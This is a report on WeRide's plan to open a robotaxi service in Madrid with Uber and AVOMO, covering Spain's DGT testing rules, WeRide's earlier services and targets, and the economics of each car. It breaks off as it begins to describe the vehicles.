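# WeRide's plan to launch a robotaxi service in Madrid by the end of 2026

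## What WeRide announced in October 2026

WeRide, a Chinese company that develops automated driving systems, aims to open a robotaxi service in Madrid by the end of 2026. A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries passengers on demand, with or without a trained person in the driver's seat as a safeguard. On 22 October 2026, Monika (2026) reported in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*, an article for the Chinese car-industry site Gasgoo, that WeRide intended to start what it calls Spain's first commercial robotaxi service. Passengers would book through the app of the American ride-hailing company Uber, and a Spanish firm, AVOMO, would run the cars.

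The date depends on the partners completing their operational preparations and meeting the applicable regulatory requirements. Both conditions were apparently still unmet in early December. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter results of 20 November, described only a permit for tests and the start of mapping around Madrid, and there seem to have been no reports of a passenger ride since.

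Little of this was new in October. The three companies had announced the project on 2 June, with a start planned for later in the year. On 10 September they announced a test permit from the Dirección General de Tráfico (DGT), Spain's national traffic authority. Awan (2026), in *Spain grants first national Level 4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit*, reported that commercial operations were due by the end of 2026, under much the same conditions. The October report only repeated this target. The competition had changed, however, because two days before that report Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had announced that it was also coming to Madrid.

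The partners control most of the operational preparations, but the regulatory requirements depend on public bodies. Awan lists the preparations as mapping, route validation and tests of operational readiness, and a company that falls behind on these can assign more cars and people to them. The October report does not name the approvals that were still missing, so readers cannot tell how much remained to be done. *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta* (Lamor, 2026), published in the business daily Cinco Días on 20 September, reported that the DGT expected robotaxis to take a long time to reach the market.

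### The three partners

WeRide supplies the technology that drives the car. In its November results, the company wrote that outside China it concentrates on driving technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the fleet and do the rest of the work. The companies call this an "asset-light" strategy. WeRide can enter a city without buying a fleet there, but the service can presumably grow only as fast as its partners are willing to buy cars. It is less clear which partner pays for the cars in Madrid.

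Uber brings its existing customers to the partnership. It sold its own self-driving division in 2020 and has since relied on other companies' systems, according to TNW's *WeRide and Uber take their robotaxi partnership to Madrid*. In Tokyo it works with the British developer Wayve and the carmaker Nissan, and in Zagreb with the Chinese developer Pony.ai and the Croatian firm Verne. The Zagreb operation became Europe's first commercial robotaxi service earlier in 2026, so WeRide claims to be first only in Spain. The first Madrid fleet has 20 cars, and an app that offered nothing else would leave most people waiting. Uber can send a human driver when no robotaxi is free.

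AVOMO, the autonomous-vehicle division of Moove Cars Group, is the fleet operator, which means it charges, cleans, maintains and dispatches the cars. It already does this for Uber in Austin and Atlanta, where according to TNW it manages around 400 vehicles with more than 200 people, or about one employee for every two cars. A driverless fleet still needs a good deal of labour, and AVOMO would provide most of it in Madrid.

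The companies also name the regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid, as a partner. They still need the support of the DGT, the national authority that issued the permit to test on public roads.

Madrid is the fourth of 15 cities in an agreement between WeRide and Uber, and would be their first joint service in Europe. The other 11 cities are to follow by 2030, and the two companies talk of tens of thousands of vehicles worldwide. Monika reported that all three partners intend to divide the work the same way in later expansion, so they have reasons beyond the fares from 20 cars to want the Madrid service to open on schedule.

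### Automation levels and other terms

The companies describe the Madrid cars as "Level 4". The term comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an engineers' association. The standard classifies driving systems from 0 to 5 by how they divide the work between the machine and the human.

At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, but the human remains the driver and has to watch the road. At Level 3, the system takes over driving in limited circumstances, and the human may look away but must take the wheel back when alerted. A Level 4 system does all the driving and handles its own failures, within stated conditions. If a sensor breaks or the weather gets too bad, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop without help from anyone inside. A Level 5 system, which nobody claims for Madrid, has no stated conditions and could drive wherever and whenever a competent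 human could.

WeRide sells systems at both ends of this range, which can make its announcements confusing. By the end of September 2026 it had delivered more than 100,000 units of WRD 3.0, a product for ordinary cars that it labels "L2++/L3". The plus signs are an industry habit and aren't part of the SAE scale. A Level 2 system labelled with plus signs may handle a busy junction, but the person at the wheel is still the driver.

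The "stated conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain, which is the roads, area, hours, weather and other circumstances for which the developer designed the system. The level means little without it, because a shuttle that circles an airport car park at walking pace and a taxi that serves a whole city at night in the rain can both be Level 4. In September the Madrid test cars were working in a zone of about 25 square kilometres between Alcobendas, a town just north of the capital, and Hortaleza, a district on its north-eastern side. The area open to passengers could be smaller or larger.

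Two kinds of operator still work with Level 4 cars. A safety operator, whom the companies also call a "vehicle specialist", is trained to watch the system from the driver's seat and take over when necessary. A remote operator supervises or assists the car from elsewhere while the system keeps driving, for instance by confirming that it may go around a lorry blocking the lane. Steering the car remotely would be different, because a human would then be driving.

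A car with a safety operator on board can still count as Level 4. Under the SAE standard, the level depends on what the developer designed the system to do, and a prototype under test takes the level of the intended product. "Spain's first Level 4 permit" can therefore cover tests with a person behind every steering wheel, which is how the Madrid tests began. The level is not based on a score or crash rate, so it doesn't measure how well the system drives.

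### Four things that "launch" can mean

Press coverage of the project has tended to conflate several events. In February, Euronews (2026) said the aim was a driverless car that users could order in the app, but added further down that Uber had not yet said whether safety drivers would be on board at first. In September, Otero's (2026) *Confirmado*, published on the motoring site Motorpasión, combined the DGT's permission and the prospect of bookable rides by the end of the year in one headline. A month later, Herrera Nieto's (2026) *Robotaxis sin conductor llegan a Madrid, Getafe y Alcobendas* described driverless robotaxis as "arriving" in three municipalities, although the news was that the DGT had authorised tests by Waymo and Uber.

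Four different things are at issue: a test permit, a public pilot with a safety operator, a paid service and a driverless service.

The DGT has granted the partners the test permit under the ES-AV programme, its framework for authorising tests of automated vehicles on public roads. The permit covers preparatory work with a specialist in each car. Lamor described about twenty black vans, full of cameras and radars, driving around the test zone to gather information on road signs, street layout and the behaviour of other drivers. This work doesn't require passengers. WeRide calls the permit an operating licence in the highlights of its November results, and explains only further down that it authorises the company's cars to carry out tests in Spain. A hurried reader will take "operating" to mean running a business rather than driving a vehicle on a road.

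The June announcement promised a first phase in which members of the public would ride with a trained safety operator in the front seat. Xinhua's *China's WeRide to launch commercial robotaxi pilot service in Madrid* (2026) described a pilot open to the public, with safety operators on board in line with Spanish rules. A pilot can be quite small, and the company running it may limit it to invited users or a few streets and charge nothing.

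Charging passengers a fare changes the legal position, because carrying people for money brings in transport law as well as traffic law. The ride itself may feel exactly like the pilot, with the same car and the same person in the driver's seat. In June the companies blurred the distinction between a pilot and a paid service by speaking of a "commercial pilot", without giving a fare or an exact date. By September the phrase was "commercial operations", and in October Monika wrote of a "commercial Robotaxi service". The omission of "pilot" may be no more than a reporter's shorthand, so it would be unwise to read much into it.

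A driverless service has nobody in the driver's seat and relies on remote operators for help. WeRide already runs such services in the Gulf, where going driverless required a separate permit. In November 2025, the company announced that it had received permission for fully driverless commercial operations in Abu Dhabi (WeRide, 2025). It expected the service to break even on each vehicle once it could run without an operator in the car. The driverless stage in Madrid has no date. The June plan was to add hundreds of vehicles as the cars met performance milestones, then move to fully driverless rides across the core urban areas.

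These four do not have to come in this order, since a company can offer free or paid rides with or without someone behind the wheel. The partners choose the order in Madrid, within what Spanish rules allow.

"Launch by the end of 2026" could then refer to several events. If it meant putting cars on the road, that had already happened in September. In June, the partners had ruled out an empty driver's seat for the opening phase. The remaining possibilities are the pilot and the paid service, and the word "commercial" suggests the paid service. The most natural reading of the October target is that members of the public would book through Uber, pay, and ride with a safety operator in front. The companies could announce a free trial for a few invited users in the last week of December as a launch, but it would fall short of what WeRide had said it would open.

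The same ambiguity may explain some of the conflicting dates in the press. On the day of the Gasgoo report, *Robotaxis en Madrid* (Rueda, 2026), an article on a small Spanish explainer site, gave 2027 as the date for commercial service by Waymo, Bolt and the Uber–WeRide partnership. The site is weak evidence against the companies' own date, but both dates could be right if a supervised pilot opens in December and regular paid rides start some months later.

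## Spain's rules for testing automated vehicles, 2015 to 2025

WeRide, Uber and AVOMO received their test permit in September 2026 under an instruction that the DGT issued in 2025. The instruction was the authority's third set of rules for automated vehicles in ten years. All three are administrative instructions signed by the DGT's director, so the authority could replace them without waiting for parliament.

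### The three instructions

The DGT's *Instruction 15/V-113*, dated 13 November 2015, was Spain's first procedure specifically for testing automated vehicles. It applied to vehicles at Levels 3, 4 and 5. Spanish vehicle law already let the DGT grant special permits for unusual research tests, and ESMARTCITY's *marco normativo de la dgt para hacer pruebas con vehiculos autonomos* (2015) reported that month that these permits covered automated vehicles too. The older law had named manufacturers, vehicle body builders and official laboratories as applicants, and the DGT added technology firms, universities and research consortia.

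An applicant had to describe the test area, explain why the test needed a public road, and show that the vehicle was mature enough. It could show the vehicle's maturity with a certificate from an accredited technical service or a test permit from another EU country. The driver had to have held a licence for two years and be ready to take full control at any moment. The DGT decided within a month, and the permit lasted up to two years.

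The DGT's *Escrito Directriz SGGMT 7/2020* (2020) revised the technical annex to make it easier to understand and to add requirements. Two years later, the DGT's *Instrucción VEH 2022/07* (2022) replaced the whole text. The main changes were that the DGT began to designate the assessors itself, as "technology recognition centres", and that every test vehicle had to carry a data recorder. The "driver" also became an "operator", who could sit in the driver's seat or at a remote control post, though the 2015 text had already allowed a driver to handle the car remotely.

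The DGT's *Instruction VEH 2025/07* (2025) was a bigger change. It created the ES-AV programme, which covers everything from prototypes to vehicles about to enter service. One reason the DGT gave was the emergence of mobility services that use fully automated or remotely driven vehicles. Fleet operators can now apply, which matters for a firm like AVOMO. The programme also admits Level 2 systems, which the earlier instructions left out. The DGT now has three months to decide on an application instead of one.

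The permit must also cover the weeks in which people drive the cars to collect mapping data. Under the older rules, a test car could leave its authorised roads as long as a human was driving. A vehicle in the ES-AV programme needs authorisation whether a human or the automated system is driving.

### The three phases

The DGT sorts tests into three phases according to the maturity of the technology and the scale of the operation.

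| | Phase 1: controlled tests | Phase 2: extensive tests | Phase 3: pre-deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the technology | New, or tried only in simulation or restricted areas | Developed enough for continuous use over a wider area | Close to sale or service |
| Vehicles at the same time | At most 3 | Up to 10 | More than 10 |
| Safety operator on board | Always | Always | Only if the system's design requires one |
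| Who may ride | The applicant's staff, technicians and mechanics | Outsiders too | Outsiders too, depending on the safety evidence so far |
| Roads and hours | Predefined roads, restricted hours | Limited only by the system's design | Limited only by the system's design |
| Insurance | €5 million | €10 million | €10 million |

A company doesn't have to start at phase 1, but it must justify the phase it proposes. Phase 3 is open to systems that already have full or partial approval, and to those that have been through an extensive test phase "or similar". The DGT does not require those earlier tests to have taken place in Spain, so a developer with a long record abroad could presumably start at phase 3. The Madrid permit covers 20 supervised cars, according to The Next Web's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit for Level 4 self-driving cars*. Only phase 3 allows that many cars to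 drive at once.

In phase 3, the DGT has more discretion over safety operators than the table suggests. Level 2 and Level 3 cars always need a person in the driver's seat. A Level 4 car may be designed to run without one, but the DGT can still require an operator, on board or remote, as a condition of the permit. The DGT can therefore permit tests with an empty driver's seat.

Outsiders may ride in phases 2 and 3, but the instruction has no rule on fares. European type approval and passenger-transport licences are separate matters.

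The authority can also adjust a permit during the tests. If the results are good, it may let the applicant add similar cars or extend the area without a new permit. If they are bad, it may reduce the fleet.

### Three ways to get a permit

Before the cars go on the road, the applicant has to show that they are safe enough to test, usually by getting an independent assessment. The assessor is either a technical body established in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or one of the DGT's technology recognition centres. In phases 1 and 2, the assessor can follow either the DGT's procedure in Appendix 4 of the instruction or a European guide to testing automated vehicles. For phase 3, the DGT's list of accepted documents includes only the European guide.

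An applicant can instead rely on a test permit from another EEA country, provided that the tests and vehicles there were similar. The DGT's *Guía de documentación para solicitudes de pruebas en Programa ES-AV*, a guide for applicants, asks for the foreign permit and the papers the company filed to get it. The company must also declare that the cars bound for Spain have the same configuration. Recognising the foreign permit avoids a second assessment, but the DGT still looks at what the other country approved.

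The "special system" is an exceptional route for phases 2 and 3. The DGT reserves it for projects with a significant impact on transport and on Spain's position in the field. The applicant submits an assessment of the vehicle and safety figures from real operations, inside or outside the EEA. In exceptional cases, instead of this assessment, the authority can accept the company's own declaration or a permit from a country outside the EEA.

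This route could be useful to WeRide, because the company runs driverless services in the Gulf. However, the outside country must be a party to either the 1949 Geneva or the 1968 Vienna treaty on road traffic.

Emirati evidence meets this condition because the United Arab Emirates joined both treaties on 10 January 2007, according to the lists of parties to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* of 1949 (the Geneva treaty) and of 1968 (the Vienna treaty). Saudi Arabia is a party to the Vienna treaty and Singapore to the Geneva treaty. Switzerland is outside the EEA but has ratified the Vienna treaty, so Swiss evidence could also qualify.

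Evidence from mainland China does not meet this requirement, because the People's Republic is not listed as a party to either the Geneva or the Vienna treaty. When China regained Hong Kong and Macao, however, it notified the United Nations that the Geneva treaty would continue to apply in both territories. A generous reading might allow evidence from Hong Kong, but not from tests in Beijing or Guangzhou. Spain signed the Vienna treaty in 1968 but never ratified it, which may explain why the DGT accepts either treaty.

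The outside country must belong to a treaty, which is easy to check. It must also resemble Spain in road and sign quality, traffic levels and road safety record, and the operations there must resemble those planned in Spain. The DGT sets no thresholds for these similarities, so whether Abu Dhabi is enough like Madrid is a matter of judgement, and the answer may differ between Madrid's northern suburbs and its old centre.

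Kilometres driven in China could still support an application, because the treaty condition does not apply to the tests used in the developer's safety analysis. They couldn't replace the independent assessor's examination of that analysis.

The DGT applies the same treaty condition to a test car's foreign registration or approval papers. A car with only Chinese papers would presumably have to run on the temporary Spanish plates that the DGT issues with the permit.

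### What assessors test under Appendix 4

For the assessment, the applicant first submits a risk analysis, the exact software version, evidence of protection against hacking and electromagnetic interference, and a description of the traffic conditions that the system cannot handle. The assessor then checks that the car matches these documents and inspects it for hazards such as sharp projections or loose equipment before the driving tests begin.

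Many of the tests check whether the operator can take over. The car must first work as an ordinary car, with manual steering and braking. Then, while it steers itself at 30 km/h, the operator must be able to change its course with a torque of no more than 10 newton metres, about the pull of a five-kilogram weight at the rim of the wheel. In another test, pressing the brake pedal at 100 km/h, or at the system's top speed if that is lower, must slow the car and end the automated mode.

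In the accelerator test, the car approaches a stationary target and starts to brake, and the operator then presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes only if it hits the target, because the test is meant to confirm that the operator's decision always overrides the system's, even when the operator is wrong. The assessor repeats the test with the emergency switch that disconnects the system.

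The car must also brake by itself to avoid a collision in every one of the following tests. It approaches a stationary vehicle at 30, 50 and 70 km/h. At 50 and 70 km/h, it also approaches a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. It follows another car at 50 km/h, at distances of 12 and 40 metres, until that car brakes hard. An adult and a child, presumably dummies, cross in front of it.

In the lane tests, the car drives on straight roads and in bends at 30, 50 and 80 km/h, and must stay within 25 centimetres of the centre of its lane. It must also obey traffic signs. An applicant can meet this requirement with a digital map instead of cameras that read signs, if it shows that it keeps the map always up to date.

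Two parts of the assessment depend on the applicant's documents. The assessor tests the car in the situations the applicant has described, such as junctions and overtaking, and the car must respond safely and as declared. The assessor also simulates failures from the applicant's risk analysis to see whether the car handles them as promised.

Most of these tests are fairly basic. The emergency-braking and lane tests draw on protocols from 2013 to 2016 that Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, wrote for driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. The general approach dates from the 2015 instruction. City driving is covered mainly through the situations the applicant chooses to describe. A pass is good evidence that a person can take over and that the car will brake for a pedestrian, but little evidence of how the car would manage alone among double-parked vans. This level of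 testing seems reasonable for phases 1 and 2, where a safety operator is always on board.

Developers often change their software, and the applicant must tell the DGT what has changed in each new version. If a change affects something the assessor certified, the car must be verified again. If it adds functions that the original application did not describe, the authorisation itself must be reviewed again.

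### Who counts as the driver

Spain's rules for testing automated vehicles treat a person as the driver, even when the system is doing all the driving. The 2015 instruction made the driver responsible at all times. Under the 2025 text, the safety operator, on board or remote, counts as the driver "for all purposes".

The operator must have held the right licence for at least two years and be able to take full control at any time. The applicant must certify that its operators know the system and are suitably trained, and it is ultimately responsible for the safe operation of the vehicles. The DGT does not specify how blame would be split after a crash. An operator who failed to brake in time could presumably be held responsible like any other motorist, while the applicant would have to answer for the car and the training.

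The rules are harder to apply when the operator is not in the vehicle. The DGT treats remote driving and remote supervision as separate jobs, and it defines the remote safety operator as someone who "shall not drive" the vehicle. That definition is hard to reconcile with another clause, which requires the same person to be able to take full control of the vehicle at all times.

The second clause could also make staffing expensive. The DGT sets no limit on how many cars one remote operator may supervise, but one person probably could not be ready to take full control of several at once. Under a strict reading of the clause, a driverless fleet would need about as many people as a supervised one.

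The connection between the operator and the car is another risk. The applicant sets its own limits for delay and image quality, and a recognition centre judges whether they are suitable. The centre also cuts the connection and then degrades it, to check that the car can stop safely on its own.

A phase 3 car might have no operator if neither its design nor its permit required one. The instruction does not specify who would be the driver in that case. The company would still be responsible for safe operation, but Spain would need a clearer rule before such cars became common.

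### Insurance, reports and the public register

The applicant needs liability cover of 5 million euros in phase 1 and 10 million in phases 2 and 3, when more cars are in use and members of the public may ride in them. The policy must identify each vehicle and cover accidents in Spain.

A permit lasts no more than two years. The company can renew it for further periods of the same length, but has to file the application documents again along with a final report on the tests. It cannot transfer the permit to another company.

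Each car carries a recorder. The DGT prefers one that stores data about the automated driving but accepts an event data recorder, which keeps information only from just before, during and after a collision. An event data recorder may be less helpful for working out why a car stopped in a junction without a collision.

The company must notify the DGT immediately of any collision or serious failure and send a detailed report within 24 hours. The report must cover what the operator did, whether the system had detected the danger, and the data from the recorder. It must also include images or sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before the event. The authority can suspend or revoke the permit after a serious incident, or if the company drives outside its area, lets its insurance lapse or keeps failing to report.

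The company must report on normal operations every six months. The report gives the distance each car has covered and breaks down the automated kilometres by type of road, day or night, and bad weather. It also lists the occasions when the system disconnected or the operator took over, the causes of the disconnections, traffic offences, emergency stops and cars that needed recovery. The main text of the 2015 and 2022 instructions did not require such reports.

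These figures would allow only a rough comparison between companies. Operators who take over early, out of caution, intervene more often than those who wait, and a company that tests on quiet roads will have fewer interventions than one that tests in the city centre.

The public may see only part of this. The DGT describes regular publication of basic data as a priority, but under the instruction it "may" publish them and is not required to. The data can include the company, permit number, phase, level of automation, number of cars and their area, and extracts from the half-yearly reports.

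Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Wins Big New Testing Approval in Spain* (2025) reports that the register lists permit FVA-03/2025 for the American carmaker Tesla, covering 19 cars with a driver-assistance system from 27 November 2025. The permit runs for two years and applies nationwide, according to EVMagz, a site about electric vehicles. An entry like this shows what a company may do, but readers need the extracts from its reports to learn how the tests are going. The first half-yearly report on the Madrid cars is unlikely to be due before January 2027, by which time the partners want the service to be open.

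## WeRide's robotaxi services before Madrid, 2017 to 2026

Developers applying to the ES-AV programme can support their applications with evidence from abroad, and WeRide, founded in 2017, has been collecting such evidence for years. At the end of October 2026 it had, by its own count, more than 2,300 robotaxis in a Level 4 fleet of about 4,100 vehicles, which also includes buses, delivery vans and street sweepers. Nearly all the figures on its services come from WeRide itself, chiefly from its financial results and its calls with analysts.

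### From Guangzhou to the Gulf and Zurich

WeRide's main Chinese service is in the southern city of Guangzhou. On an earnings call on 24 November 2025, WeRide (2025) reported more than 300 robotaxis there and over 100 in Beijing. Passengers could book driverless cars in both cities through the company's app. The paid driverless service in Guangzhou ran day and night, but only in Huangpu district, over about 150 square kilometres. By August 2026, the driverless area had tripled since the end of 2025 and included Tianhe, one of the city's busiest commercial districts.

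Demand seems to have grown too. WeRide's cars in China averaged 15 rides a day in the six months to March 2026 and 21 in the third quarter. An earlier peak of 25 rides a day, in Guangzhou in November 2025, coincided with promotional discounts.

WeRide's managers talk about an "Abu Dhabi model" that they want to copy in other cities. Commercial rides in Abu Dhabi began in December 2024, with a safety operator in the car. By November 2025, WeRide had nearly 100 robotaxis there, covering about half of the city's core area. Each car averaged 12 rides in a 12-hour shift, so the fleet completed at most about 1,200 rides a day. Rides cost the same as ordinary Uber rides, and a customer who ordered an ordinary car could get a robotaxi.

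In October 2025 WeRide obtained the permit that removed the requirement for an operator in the car in Abu Dhabi. Late in November, it and Uber began charging for driverless rides on Yas Island and planned to extend them to the rest of the city. The permit came about ten months after the first commercial rides, and the first driverless fare came almost a year after them. WeRide also names a local platform, TXAI, among its partners, so its experience in Abu Dhabi may go back further than these dates suggest.

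WeRide moved faster in Dubai, where it received a trial permit in September 2025 and opened rides to the public before the end of the year. In April 2026, about seven months after receiving the permit, it started paid driverless rides with Uber and the city's Roads and Transport Authority, according to its half-year results, *截至2026年6月30日止六个月的中期业绩公告* (2026). Dubai's authorities could presumably draw on a year of experience in the neighbouring emirate.

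WeRide has taken longer to introduce driverless rides in Riyadh. Uber customers there have been able to ride in its cars since October 2025, but when WeRide announced the Madrid project in June 2026, it still only hoped to start driverless rides in Riyadh soon (*文远知行Robotaxi驶入全球第12城，携手Uber落地西班牙首个Robotaxi服务*, 2026). Its August results listed Abu Dhabi and Dubai as the cities in the region where it runs driverless cars.

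WeRide's most advanced robotaxi project in Europe is in the Furttal, a valley outside Zurich, where it works with the Swiss federal railways. The Swiss roads office granted it a permit for driverless robotaxis in November 2025. The service has since opened, but the only driverless operation WeRide has reported around Zurich is a shuttle bus at the airport. The robotaxis apparently still carry safety operators, a year after the permit. In Singapore, WeRide opened a public service in the Punggol district in 2026 with Grab, a South-East Asian ride-hailing company.

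On WeRide's March 2026 earnings call, Tony Han, its founder and chief executive, said a business needs at least 50 driverless cars in a city of a million people to count as a robotaxi company (WeRide, 2026). He was talking about competitors, and he dismissed those that have ten cars with safety drivers. A Madrid service with 20 supervised cars would not meet his standard.

### The Uber agreement and the asset-light model

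In May 2025, WeRide and Uber signed an agreement covering 15 additional cities. By June 2026 they counted four as done, apparently Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Riyadh and Madrid. That count is generous, because the Abu Dhabi service was already running when they signed the agreement and the Madrid service had not yet carried a passenger. In August, WeRide added greater Zurich as the fifth joint project.

WeRide has used the phrase "tens of thousands" of vehicles by 2030 for the Middle East alone, for its partnership with Uber and for its worldwide fleet. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, the company gave a long-term goal of hundreds of thousands of autonomous vehicles by 2030, according to Barchart's *WeRide Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Even 20,000 robotaxis by the end of 2030 would require the fleet to grow by nearly 70% a year. This is possible, since the fleet roughly tripled in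 the year to October 2026, but it's hard to treat these numbers as a plan.

In China, WeRide owns most of its robotaxis and keeps the fares. Abroad, under the asset-light model, it sells the cars to partners, then earns an annual licence fee and a share of the fares for the five to seven years that a car lasts. The partner bears much of the risk that a car will stand idle.

The fare split is confidential. On the November 2025 call, Jennifer Li, the chief financial officer, gave analysts two examples for a busy car in the Middle East, which takes in more than $90,000 a year. WeRide would receive about $30,000 at a 30% share and about $60,000 at a 70% share. At 70%, the other companies would have less than $30,000 to pay for the car, its upkeep and Uber's commission, so WeRide would probably also pay some of those costs.

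### The economics of one car

A robotaxi has to earn enough to cover the cost of its sensors, computers and remote operators. Its main saving over an ordinary taxi is the driver's pay, and a safety operator in the front seat cancels that saving. This is why WeRide ties break-even to driverless operation.

WeRide does not publish the full costs of a car, but its statements about Abu Dhabi allow a rough calculation. It rests on these assumptions:

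- **Fares:** 25 rides a day bring in $90,000 a year. This is WeRide's own figure and comes to just under $10 a ride.
- **Car and running costs:** $43,000 a year for a car that works 12 hours a day. WeRide says that 12 rides a day are enough to break even in Abu Dhabi, and 12 rides a day bring in about $43,000 a year. The figure is right only if "break even" means that fares cover all the costs of a driverless car.
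- **Longer hours:** another $10,000 a year for charging, cleaning and wear if the car works around the clock. This is a guess.
- **Safety operators:** $20,000 a year for each, working 1,800 hours. This is also a guess, since WeRide gives no wage. One seat takes 2.4 people to fill for 12 hours a day all year, and 4.9 people for 24 hours.

| Per car and year | 12 hours, driverless | 12 hours, with operator | 24 hours, driverless | 24 hours, with operator |
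|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides per day | 12 | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| Fares | $43,000 | $43,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Car and running costs | $43,000 | $43,000 | $53,000 | $53,000 |
| Safety operators | $0 | $49,000 | $0 | $97,000 |
| Result | $0 | –$49,000 | +$37,000 | –$60,000 |

With an operator on board, the car loses more when it works longer hours, because each extra hour costs more in wages than it brings in. Without one, the longer day produces the profit. The surplus of $37,000 is about 41% of fares, close to the contribution margin of more than 40% that WeRide is aiming for, according to MarketBeat's *WeRide Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. (A contribution margin leaves out the company's general costs, such as research.)

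The result doesn't depend much on the guessed wage. On a 24-hour day, a supervised car would break even only if each operator cost less than about $8,000 a year. On a 12-hour day at the guessed wage, it would need about 26 rides to break even, and WeRide reported a little over 20 on good days.

Driverless cars still need remote operators, and the cost per car depends on how many cars each operator supervises. At the same wage, round-the-clock service costs almost $10,000 per car per year with one operator for every ten cars, and about $2,400 with one for every 40. WeRide says it reached 40 cars per operator in China by March 2026, up from ten in 2024. If the DGT read its remote-operator clause strictly, the ratio in Spain would fall back towards one operator per car, and most of the saving would disappear.

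Wages are higher in Madrid. If an operator there costs an employer $35,000 a year, staffing one car for 12 hours a day costs about $85,000 a year, and staffing 20 cars costs $1.7 million. The partners could easily afford that to enter a new market, so cost doesn't rule out a small supervised service by the end of 2026. Staffing 300 cars would cost about $25 million a year, with no prospect of a profit however many people wanted to ride. The partners therefore have good reason to keep the service small until the DGT lets them remove the operators.

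### What the latest results show

In the third quarter of 2026, WeRide's revenue rose 88% from a year earlier to 321.5 million yuan ($48.0 million). Robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan for the first time and made up about a third of the total. In 2025, robotaxis brought in 22% of revenue and buses 34%, according to KrASIA's *WeRide revenue surges on robotaxi growth but losses remain high*. More than 90% of the third-quarter robotaxi revenue came from abroad. Robotaxi revenue includes sales of cars to partners, so it's unclear how much came from passengers.

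WeRide also announced that its Guangzhou service had reached positive unit economics, meaning that a car brings in more than it costs to run. *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), an article on the news site 凤凰网, noted that the company disclosed no profit or loss per car. The claim is plausible for a driverless service with 21 rides a day, but outsiders cannot check which costs it includes.

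The revenue figures also make it unclear how many cars in the fleet total regularly carry paying passengers. If less than a tenth of robotaxi revenue came from China, the Chinese cars earned at most about 11 million yuan in the quarter. At an assumed fare of 20 yuan, a car with the reported 21 rides a day would earn nearly 39,000 yuan a quarter, so fewer than 300 such cars would earn the full amount. WeRide has about 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East, presumably most of them in China. Either Chinese fares are much lower than 20 yuan or most of these cars carry paying passengers on far fewer than 21 rides a day. In March, the company described its 800 Chinese robotaxis as a "commercial and testing fleet", which supports the second explanation.

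WeRide as a whole still lost 310 million yuan in the quarter, about the same as a year earlier. The loss would have grown if departing employees had not forfeited shares that WeRide had already booked as a cost. Excluding share-based pay and changes in the value of its investments, the loss rose 22% to 337 million yuan. Research and development alone cost 1.45 times revenue.

凤凰网 calculates that the company's cash and similar reserves fell by about 2.47 billion yuan in nine months, to 4.66 billion. At that rate they would last about 17 months, but Li says they will last more than four years under the current business plan. Share purchases may explain part of the fall, since the board approved up to $100 million for them in March. Even if the reserves lasted only 17 months, they would not run out until about the end of February 2028, so a shortage of money is unlikely to delay the opening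 in Madrid.

### Earlier targets and what became of them

WeRide announced most of the targets below on its calls in November 2025 and March 2026. The outcomes come mainly from its August and November 2026 results.

| Target | Announced | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised public rides in Dubai | November 2025 | End of 2025 | Met |
| Paid driverless rides in Dubai | November 2025 | 2026 | Met in April |
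| Driverless public robotaxi service near Zurich | November 2025 | First half of 2026 | Apparently missed |
| 1,000 cars in the Middle East | Mid-November 2025 | 2026 | About 600 at the end of October |
| More than 500 cars in the Middle East | 24 November 2025 | 2026 | Met by the end of October |
| Public rides in Punggol, Singapore | March 2026 | April 2026 | Open by August at the latest |
| 2,600 robotaxis worldwide | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | More than 2,300 at the end of October |
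| Shuttle bus in Leuven, Belgium, with no safety operator in front | August 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | No sign of it in the November results |
| Commercial service in Madrid | June 2026 | End of 2026 | No passenger rides reported |

WeRide's worldwide target of 2,000 to 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026 is within reach. The company had around 750 in October 2025, according to ChinaEVHome's *WeRide CEO Bullish on Overseas Growth, Sees Break-even Point Approaching* (2025). Quartr's *WeRide (WRD) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reported 1,023 in January and about 1,300 in May. In the three months to the end of October 2026, WeRide added roughly 160 a month, and two more months at that pace would bring the total to just over 2,600. This target is also easier to meet than a promise to open a service, because WeRide can count a car before it carries passengers.

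WeRide's progress in the Middle East is harder to judge because it gave two targets. In mid-November 2025 it was aiming for 1,000 cars, but a week later Han told analysts "more than 500", without explaining the difference. WeRide has already met the lower target. It will almost certainly miss the higher one, because it would have to add about 400 cars in the last two months of 2026, after adding about 200 in the previous three.

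WeRide's targets for opening services are a better guide to Madrid. It met both of its Dubai targets, and the first was similar to the Madrid one. In Dubai, WeRide received a trial permit in September and opened supervised rides on Uber by the end of the year. It also received its Madrid test permit in September, and plans to open the same kind of service there in about the same time. The year-end date was therefore realistic when the partners set it, at least technically.

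However, WeRide's record in Europe is worse. Near Zurich, it already had a permit for driverless operation when it promised a service for the first half of 2026, but it appears to have missed that date. The Leuven shuttle may also be late. Both targets involved removing a safety operator, which the Madrid partners do not plan to do at first, so these delays are more relevant to Madrid's later driverless stage than to its opening.

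Dubai is also an imperfect comparison because its transport authority was both WeRide's regulator and its partner. It issued the trial permit and later helped to launch the paid driverless service. The DGT is not a partner in Madrid, and its test permit does not settle whether the companies may charge passengers. WeRide's record makes a supervised launch around the end of the year plausible, but a delay of some months would also fit that record, especially if the partners were still waiting for an approval.

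## How the cars drive and what is known about their safety

The Madrid cars are GXRs, five-seat electric vans that WeRide developed with Farizon, the commercial-vehicle arm of the Chinese carmaker Geely. According to WeRide's specifications, the van is just over five metres long and has a top speed of 120 km/h. It keeps its steering wheel and pedals, so a safety operator can drive it manually.

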